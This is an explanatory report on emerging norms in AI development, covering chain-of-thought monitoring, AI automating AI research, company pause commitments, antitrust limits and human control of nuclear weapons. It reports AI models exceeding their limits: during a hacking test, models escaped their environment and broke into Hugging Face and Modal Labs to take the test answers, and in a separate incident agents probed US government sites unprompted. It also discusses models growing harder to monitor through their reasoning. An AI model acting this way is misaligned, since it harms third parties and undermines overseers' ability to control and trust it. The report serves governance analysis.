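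The reaction was sharper than it had been to the accidental grading. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) accused OpenAI of being about to cross a safety "redline" and cited the position paper against it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written that paper and has warned against a race to build models nobody can monitor. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to report on the subject to its AI Office but doesn't forbid them to make changes. OpenAI released another Astra model in November.

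That month OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, published evidence that the problem goes beyond one design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning. Later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond reading models' written reasoning.

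### A norm that has not had to cost much

Companies that don't grade a model's written reasoning during training give up something useful, but not much. OpenAI's experiment showed that a little of this training can make a model more capable, but the gain was temporary and the company would have lost a valuable source of information.

Almost everyone involved gives practical reasons for the rule. Even Mowshowitz, whose word "forbidden" sounds moral, explains it by what a developer would lose. The position paper and Anwar and colleagues weigh the practice's benefits against its drawbacks, and both would allow exceptions. Researchers do not seem to lose standing by proposing such exceptions.

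The response to breaches is the best evidence that the norm is real. Three competitors admitted mistakes they could probably have concealed, and at least two changed how they work. The record on self-replication is worse, because developers loosened their own thresholds and hardly anyone objected. Avoiding grading a model's reasoning is still a professional norm and not yet a taboo, because staff treat a breach more as a serious engineering failure than as a disgrace.

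No company has yet had to choose between this norm and a much better model, because grading the reasoning isn't how to build one. Companies do face that choice with designs like the one reported for Astra, but these designs don't break the rule, because a developer could keep every grader from seeing the chain of thought and still sell a model that does most of its thinking outside it.

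## Letting AI systems develop their successors

Frontier developers warn that AI may soon develop its own successors faster than people can follow, yet they keep handing more of their research to AI. In July 2026, more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to help create the means to slow this down. Seven weeks later, customers sued four of the companies, alleging that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

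### From writing code to running research

*Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system designs and builds a better system without human help, and the better one then does the same. No company has reached that point, but developers have been moving towards it in small steps. In 2023 their engineers were copying short pieces of code from chatbots. By 2026 they were giving AI agents hours of work at a time, and the agents were passing some of it to other agents.

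Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures from inside a company. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

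Claude can also carry out research once somebody has set the goal. In one project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had worked for a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 worth of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and decided how to score the answers. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

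Choosing what to work on is harder for the models. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of five months earlier. But when Anthropic repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' ideas only about 20 percent of the time.

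### No obvious place to stop

It would be hard to base a taboo on the share of code that Claude writes, because nothing special happens when that share passes 80 or 90 percent. For nuclear weapons, "none" could serve as what Schelling called a focal point. That limit is no longer possible for AI development because every leading developer already uses AI to build AI, and people could argue that any higher limit should be slightly higher still.

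The Beijing scientists' red line rules out AI that improves itself without explicit human approval, but a company could comply by having an engineer approve whatever the agents propose. Anthropic says its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic has tried to define a threshold for how much a model can speed up AI research. A model crosses it if it could achieve in one year what took two years between 2018 and 2024. Applying this requires estimating how fast research would have gone without the model, and honest people could easily disagree about that. Anthropic (2026) admits that its earlier thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed the quick tests, and stronger models were available before the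 slower studies finished.

Automation also helps the people who want AI to be safe. The agents in Anthropic's project were doing safety research, and a strict rule against AI doing AI research would have stopped them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule that could have stopped it from letting AI systems develop their successors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's safety framework included a promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with a list of things it will do regardless of its competitors and a more ambitious list it recommends to the whole industry. It said of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

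Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985 gives this argument some support, since the United States kept testing after Gorbachev stopped and the Soviet Union eventually resumed.

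Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. This promise doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation most people worry about.

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything.

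In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. It said this would be difficult to coordinate, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

### July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, with their usual refusals turned down. The models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs. Nobody had told the models to attack either company.

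Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible. OpenAI then cut off its own researchers' access to the prototype.

The incident is relevant to letting AI systems develop their successors, although these models were not doing that. They had broken out of a test to get a better score, and a model that does AI research also often works towards a score and needs access to its developer's computers. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over control of AI development to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

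A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the American government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

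Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. More than 1,300 employees had signed by 4 August, when Congressman Gottheimer backed the statement in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

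The mild request probably made this possible. A 2025 open letter demanded a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely and the public supports it. The letter drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but a company could hardly endorse it and go on as before. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the 2026 statement was "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately.

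The statement made it respectable for an AI executive to talk about slowing down. But if there were a taboo, an executive who proposed automating research faster would lose standing, and there is no sign of that.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI's conduct changed more than Anthropic's at first. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor its models much more closely, which took about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures took time and computing power that OpenAI could have used to compete in a close race.

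OpenAI had a written reason to accept them. Its safety framework promised a pause at the highest level of risk, and the company had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. This pledge may therefore have influenced OpenAI's decision, although Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting the framework. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

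In September OpenAI paused training again after its agents took actions on federal government websites that nobody had requested. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" in future too. The same week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

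OpenAI presented both pauses as time to improve its safeguards, and neither limited how much research AI may do. Its August plan relies on more automation, because the company expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defending against other models. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

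On 30 November, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

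The waiting period is short, and older models can keep working during it. But it restricts the practice itself, and Anthropic's staff can check compliance with a calendar, which they couldn't do with a threshold for the speed of research. Other companies could adopt it easily, and like the 1899 promise on gas shells, it could become a basis for stricter rules.

OpenAI published its own proposal that day, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for companies to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each new level. In a 2026 commentary, the education researcher Stephen Downes called this a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". A limit that companies can raise whenever they feel confident is weak, though OpenAI would still have to explain each increase.

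### Can employees enforce a norm?

AI companies depend on a small number of researchers whom their rivals would gladly hire. If enough of them refused to work on automating research, a company would have to take their objections seriously. Experts support stopping in principle. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for companies to halt together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

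The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz quotes a first-day count of 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Nearly a quarter therefore preferred to hide their names on a statement that their own chief executives might sign, so few would probably refuse an assignment openly.

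In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a greater sacrifice, urging employees who care about safety to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). At least one researcher, Jacob Coxon, had already resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). There is no sign that enough people have left to slow a company down.

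Resignations also have a drawback, because outsiders rely on insiders to tell them how much of a company's research AI is doing, and the employees most likely to speak up are the ones Bengio wants to leave. Anthropic's current policy lets staff report violations anonymously, but that helps only while someone there is willing to report them.

Automation will also weaken the employees' position. In 1974 nobody could splice genes without biologists, so their refusal stopped the work. An AI researcher who quits in protest leaves behind agents that can do a growing part of the job. Employees therefore have more power to enforce a limit now than they will have in two years.

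People outside the companies have tried shaming them. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Such a group can hardly share a norm against automating research, but its members could all object to hypocrisy, and a company can avoid that charge by never promising anything.

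Amodei announced his delay twelve days later. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had reasons to care about its reputation, but he said the company was acting on its own initiative. The earlier statement may have had some influence on the decision, but the timing alone isn't enough to tell.

### An obstacle that governments don't face

No law prevented governments from agreeing to stop testing nuclear weapons, but American antitrust law forbids competing companies to agree to limit what they produce. AI companies may each decide to slow down, even at the same time, but they take a legal risk if they arrange it together. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", mentioned antitrust as one difficulty in coordinating a slowdown.

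An informal norm can break antitrust law even if it is meant to protect the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule in the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics that kept members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law did not allow that defence. AI safety campaigners hope for the same kind of norm, one that a profession adopts in the name of public safety.

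On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

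A norm is unlikely to spread if its supporters keep quiet, and company lawyers will probably advise executives to say less if public support for restraint can become evidence in court. It would be even harder to check that rivals have slowed down, because the companies would have to share plans that competitors normally keep from each other. However, American courts let competitors lobby the government together, so "Pacing the Frontier" carried less legal risk than a direct agreement between the same companies would have.

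The subscribers have some reason to worry, because a joint slowdown could let the leading companies charge for older models for longer and spend less on new ones. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the problem. According to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use such guidance to specify which conversations are safe, such as sharing details of an accident, without allowing companies to divide up the market.

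### Promises made to governments

Companies can also make promises to a government rather than each other. On 29 September, three days after Trump's remark about brakes was reported, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

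These steps concern how companies check their work and don't settle how much of that work AI may do. But an auditor inside a company could find out whether the company follows a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which nobody outside the company can do now.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by his office, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A compact that doesn't define control would restrain nobody, because every frontier developer would say that it already keeps humans in control. But other governments could still quote the compact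 when a member ignores it, as they can with the G20's 2022 statement that nuclear threats are "inadmissible".

### Weeks of delay

No leading developer has given up automated research, which is usable and gives a company an enormous advantage. OpenAI gave up some weeks of training after an embarrassing accident, and Anthropic gave up at least six weeks. Both companies also held back finished models from release.

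Most of the reasons people give are about danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI expects AI's ability to create better AI to reach a critical point, like "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and others say society needs time to prepare. In its November proposal, OpenAI comes closer to a principle when it says people must keep control of their own future, but it also calls building smarter AI "imperative".

It is hard to say what would breach a taboo against letting AI systems develop their successors. The attack on Hugging Face was widely treated as a serious failure, and OpenAI neither denied nor defended it, but the offence was breaking into another company's computers, not using AI to build AI. Anthropic's announcement that Claude wrote most of the company's code was partly a warning and partly a boast, and Anthropic had no need to apologise.

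The restraint has been weakest when it could have put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because keeping it might have meant falling behind, and both companies now say that a serious slowdown has to include their competitors. An agreement between them might be illegal unless a government arranges it.

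## What would show that an AI taboo is taking hold

Outsiders have to judge whether an AI taboo is taking hold from what companies publish, what their staff say, and how people react when a company crosses a line. Historians know what Eisenhower thought of the nuclear taboo from minutes that his staff took and a later government released. AI companies don't release minutes of their meetings, and an answer from historians in thirty years would come too late to help decide whether a law is needed.

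### Talk, conduct and reactions

Political scientists disagree about how to measure the strength of a norm. According to *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, a 2025 handbook chapter, their assessments vary widely with the concepts they start from and often reach competing conclusions. They disagree, for example, about whether to count behaviour as evidence of a norm's strength.

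Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define a norm's strength as the extent of collective expectations about a principled idea. They measure how widely governments agree with the idea and how far international institutions have adopted it, but not whether governments comply. They applied this method to two norms about how countries should deal with past abuses, and found that legal accountability, which became a norm in the early 1990s, is now strong, while truth-seeking, which emerged later, is still weak. Leaving out compliance keeps the norm separate from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. But a rule that every government endorsed and none obeyed would score well, which is a serious drawback for AI, where endorsements are plentiful.

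Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, count both talk and behaviour. They consider a norm stable as long as people still describe breaches as breaches and compliance stays fairly high. In a 2019 article, which Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) summarise in *Norms*, they used four indicators. Applied to AI, these would be:

- *Concordance*: do developers and governments endorse the limit in their policies and statements?
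- *Reactions of third parties*: what do customers, employees and governments do when a developer breaks it?
- *Compliance*: do developers consistently keep to it?
- *Implementation*: have they built it into their routines, for instance with software that stops a grader from seeing a model's reasoning?

The first sign tends to get the most attention because anyone can check it from a desk. The 1936 submarine rules would have scored very well on it in the summer of 1939, but navies on both sides broke them in the war that began that September.

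Compliance can also be a misleading sign of a norm's strength. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) argue in *Why norms rarely die* that compliance is not the best way to tell whether a norm is under challenge. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest, for example, that American torture might even strengthen the ban on torture if the United States defends it as an exception or other governments condemn it. But they add that constant breaches will eventually destroy a norm, because people stop trusting each other to keep it.

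What people argue about is often more informative than how much they argue. If engineers disagree about whether a filter on training examples counts as grading a model's reasoning, they are disputing how the norm applies, and settling the question may make the norm clearer. If they say that grading the reasoning is fine because it produces better models, they are disputing whether the norm is valid. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that the first kind of dispute strengthened the norm that governments are responsible for protecting people from atrocities. Disputes over the whaling ban moved from application to validity, and the ban became weaker. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) found a similar pattern across six cases, including torture and the slave trade. Outsiders can already apply this test to AI because developers argue about their practices publicly, even when they don't disclose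 how they train their models.

### When restraint is evidence

A company's restraint is evidence of a norm only if the company would have been less likely to hold back without one. Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that developers share a norm against publishing the weights of dangerous models. That is odds of 1 to 4. The observer then sees what one developer does with a dangerous model:

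| What the observer sees (all numbers invented) | Chance of this with a norm | Chance without one | Odds of a norm multiply by | New chance that a norm exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells access keeps its weights private | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| An open-weight developer holds its model back | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| An open-weight developer publishes | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |
| An open-weight developer holds back while an export ban looks likely | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% |

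A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, so doing so is no evidence of a taboo, however often the company explains its principles. When an open-weight developer withholds a model's weights, the probability that a taboo is taking hold rises from 20% to 60%. Most of that increase disappears if the developer might be trying to avoid a ban, so restraint is stronger evidence when no law is on the way.

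If a second open-weight developer also holds back, the odds multiply by six again and the chance of a norm rises to 90 percent. This calculation is valid only if the two decisions are independent. If both companies fear the same regulator or share an investor, their two decisions provide little more evidence than one.

The hardest thing to estimate is how a developer would behave without a norm, but its past behavior is a fair guide. If it published each of its last ten models within a week of finishing them, holding back the eleventh would need an explanation.

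### Six things to look for

**Developers give up something they could have used.** The best evidence would be an open-weight developer that finished a leading model, found it dangerous, and kept the weights private permanently, even after a competitor published something similar and took its users. If the developer published as soon as the competitor did, that would suggest it had only been unwilling to go first. The speed at which a norm spreads can be misleading. The norm against plastic microbeads in cosmetics spread quickly around the world, partly because it cost companies little, according to Dal Mastio and Panizza, who cite a 2018 study. An AI practice that every developer abandons within a year may also have had a cheap substitute. Outsiders will miss some cases of restraint, because a company that quietly drops a project may never mention it.

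**Employees treat a proposal as unthinkable.** Internal messages might show that somebody suggested the practice for a good commercial reason and that colleagues refused to discuss its merits. Such messages can become public through former employees or lawsuits. A spreadsheet comparing the practice's profits with the likely fines would be strong evidence against a taboo. A lack of any messages about the practice is ambiguous, because employees may have seen no use for it, and company lawyers often advise staff not to put sensitive ideas in writing.

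**Companies report their own accidents and repair them.** A report is the most convincing evidence of a taboo when outsiders couldn't have discovered the breach and the repair is expensive. Withdrawing or retraining a model would be much stronger evidence than the changes to procedures that followed the accidental grading of models' reasoning. A company that waits for a journalist to find the problem, or denies that it was a problem, is behaving as if there were no norm. A rise in reports may not mean that breaches are increasing, because reports should also rise when companies start taking a norm seriously and searching for breaches.

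**A developer suffers losses after deliberately breaking the taboo.** Employees might resign, conferences might refuse its papers, cloud companies might close its accounts, and customers might leave. These losses would be convincing evidence if people named the breach as their reason and stayed away after the news coverage ended. Vitalik Buterin rebuked the maker of Automaton, who apparently faced nothing worse, so anyone considering something similar had little to fear. Losses can also have other causes. AI researchers change jobs often, so it would help to compare the developer's departures with its rivals' in the same months.

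**Rivals in other countries observe the same limit.** If American and Chinese developers both observed a limit without an agreement, and each gave something up to do so, it would be hard to explain as a local fashion or a way to please one government. If the limit held only in countries whose companies lost nothing by observing it, that would count against the norm. Similar wording in company policies is weak evidence, because policy teams copy each other's documents. Companies' beliefs about their rivals also matter. Dal Mastio and Panizza explain that people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it and to approve of them for doing so. A company that wrongly thinks its foreign rivals are cheating might therefore abandon a limit that all of them would have kept.

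**A company keeps the limit in its safety framework when a model reaches it.** Until then, the company hasn't had to give anything up to respect the limit. A company would pass this test by announcing that its model had reached the threshold, taking the measures it had promised, and leaving the framework unchanged. It would fail by raising the threshold shortly before a model was likely to cross it. Some revisions honestly correct badly designed thresholds, though, and a company can also leave a threshold in place but test its models too weakly for any to reach it. Outsiders can save each version of a framework and compare the dates of its changes with the release dates of new models.

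### What surveys and comparisons show so far

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. The comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts how many frameworks contain each kind of commitment:

| Commitment, as of December 2025 | Frameworks out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on models in use | 12 |
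| Security against theft of the weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

This mostly measures agreement, and fewer frameworks include a commitment the more demanding it is. The frameworks also agree more about some dangers than others. Eleven of the twelve mention biological or similar weapons, and six mention AI that automates AI research. Only the framework from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, explicitly lists self-replication among its main dangers.

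A high count can suggest that companies support a norm they don't hold. The eleven frameworks that include security for model weights address theft, and one of them belongs to Meta, which had itself published the weights of many models. Counts also go out of date. Anthropic was among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but it withdrew its promise to pause about two months later.

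California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so having a framework is no longer evidence of an informal norm among the companies the law covers. The limits in those frameworks are still evidence of one, because the law requires developers to describe their thresholds but leaves them a lot of freedom over where to set them.

Company ratings combine several of these measures. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave none of eight developers an overall grade above C+. None got more than a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. Such grades can show which companies are careful, but companies get credit for publishing a policy as well as for following it, so an outsider looking for a norm would need the separate scores.

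Surveys are better evidence of worry than of a taboo. The same institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Such a large majority could help campaigners, but the question was about a distant product, and respondents gave nothing up by agreeing. We would learn even less from a poll about grading a model's chain of thought, since most people have never heard of the practice and would be reacting to the wording.

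Researchers' opinions are more relevant because researchers do the work. In August and September 2025, a team including Severin Field and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from companies and universities. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Yet the researchers were divided over whether regulators should set red lines, and almost all preferred measures to make companies more open. People who held a taboo would accept a red line much more readily. The sample was small and not random.

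Simmons and Jo's *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* recommends looking at the beliefs, words and actions of many kinds of people. For international criminal law, it includes rebel groups as well as governments and the public. The nearest equivalent to rebel groups in AI may be the hobbyists who remove models' refusals and share the results. If they began to refuse certain requests from each other, that would be evidence of a norm in a way that no company policy could be.

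### An experiment on developers

A survey experiment could distinguish a taboo from ordinary caution among AI developers. *Atomic Aversion*, which varied the military advantage of a nuclear strike, offers a template, but nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on developers.

Researchers at a university could recruit 800 employees of American and Chinese developers and promise them anonymity. Each would read one short story in which a colleague proposes a change to how the company trains its next model. The researchers would vary three things at random:

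- The benefit: the change would put the company either one month or one year ahead of its rivals.
- The risk: outside testers have found either that the change makes the model's misbehaviour much harder to detect, or that it makes no difference.
- The method: the change either penalises the model for what it writes in its reasoning, or alters the model's design so that it writes less of its reasoning down.

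Respondents would say whether they would approve the change, whether they would work on it, and whether they would trust the colleague less for suggesting it. These invented results for grading the reasoning show the difference between caution and a taboo:

| Benefit and risk in the story (all numbers invented) | Approval if people are cautious | Approval if they hold a taboo |
|---|---|---|
| One month ahead, harder to detect misbehaviour | 10% | 3% |
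| One year ahead, harder to detect misbehaviour | 45% | 6% |
| One year ahead, no difference | 85% | 15% |

Cautious people change their minds when the benefit grows or the risk disappears, but people who hold a taboo hardly do, and they think worse of the colleague who asked. If they also accepted the new design when it hid just as much misbehaviour, the experiment would have found a permissive effect too.

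With 800 respondents, 400 would read about each benefit. If approval was near 50 percent, a gap of less than about seven percentage points between the two groups could be due to chance. Recruiting that many people would be difficult but possible, since "Pacing the Frontier" attracted more than 1,100 signatures on its first day. People who sign such letters may care more about safety than their colleagues do, so the researchers would need to recruit more widely.

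Low approval in every version could also mean the benefits were too small to tempt anyone, or respondents didn't believe the testers who found no risk. The researchers could check by asking respondents what they believed and by including an unpopular practice that nobody considers taboo. Even a clear result would cover only employees, and a chief executive might decide differently.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

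The United States and China have found it easier to agree on AI in nuclear decisions than on how companies develop it. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reports that China had not said this before.

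The statement is clear and covers the two countries that lead in AI. But Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not come from concern that either country was about to let AI control its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision for themselves, just as the company that sells access has its own reasons to keep its weights private, so the two governments' restraint so far is little evidence of a norm.

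Xi met President Trump in Washington in September 2026. China's account of the talks contains the phrase "always under human control", quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

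After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a broader agreement in a television interview. He said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

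Bessent's version covers more military decisions than the 2024 statement, but its standard is weaker. He did not mention nuclear weapons or say what makes an operation "major". A human can be "involved" without being in control, for example by approving a computer's list of targets faster than anyone could read it.

Sweijs and Romansky argue in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that norms must be adoptable, verifiable and enforceable to affect behaviour. They also warn of "norm signalling", in which governments endorse a norm for their reputation but change nothing. The nuclear statement was easy to adopt but would be much harder to verify. Inspectors would have to examine the launch software or watch how officers use it, and nuclear powers are unlikely to let a rival do either.

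Outsiders could still see some evidence. The statements would look binding if a military rejected a faster system because it left people too little time to decide, and recorded that reason in its budget or procurement documents. Rules giving officers the authority and time to overrule a machine would also be evidence, especially if officers did so in exercises without damaging their careers. A government could also use the new incident channel to admit that one of its systems had acted without approval. If a third country automated part of its nuclear command, Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether to condemn it, even if it was an ally.

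It would be a bad sign if both governments kept repeating the phrase while their armed forces shortened the time for human review. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe research by Bode and Huelss on autonomous weapons, which found that norms can develop from how militaries build, test and use a weapon, without public debate. These norms may contradict what governments say they believe. Officers who spend years approving whatever a system recommends may come to regard that as proper human control.

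Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. A joint written statement that named nuclear weapons and used "control" instead of "involved" would give other governments and later presidents something definite to hold them to.
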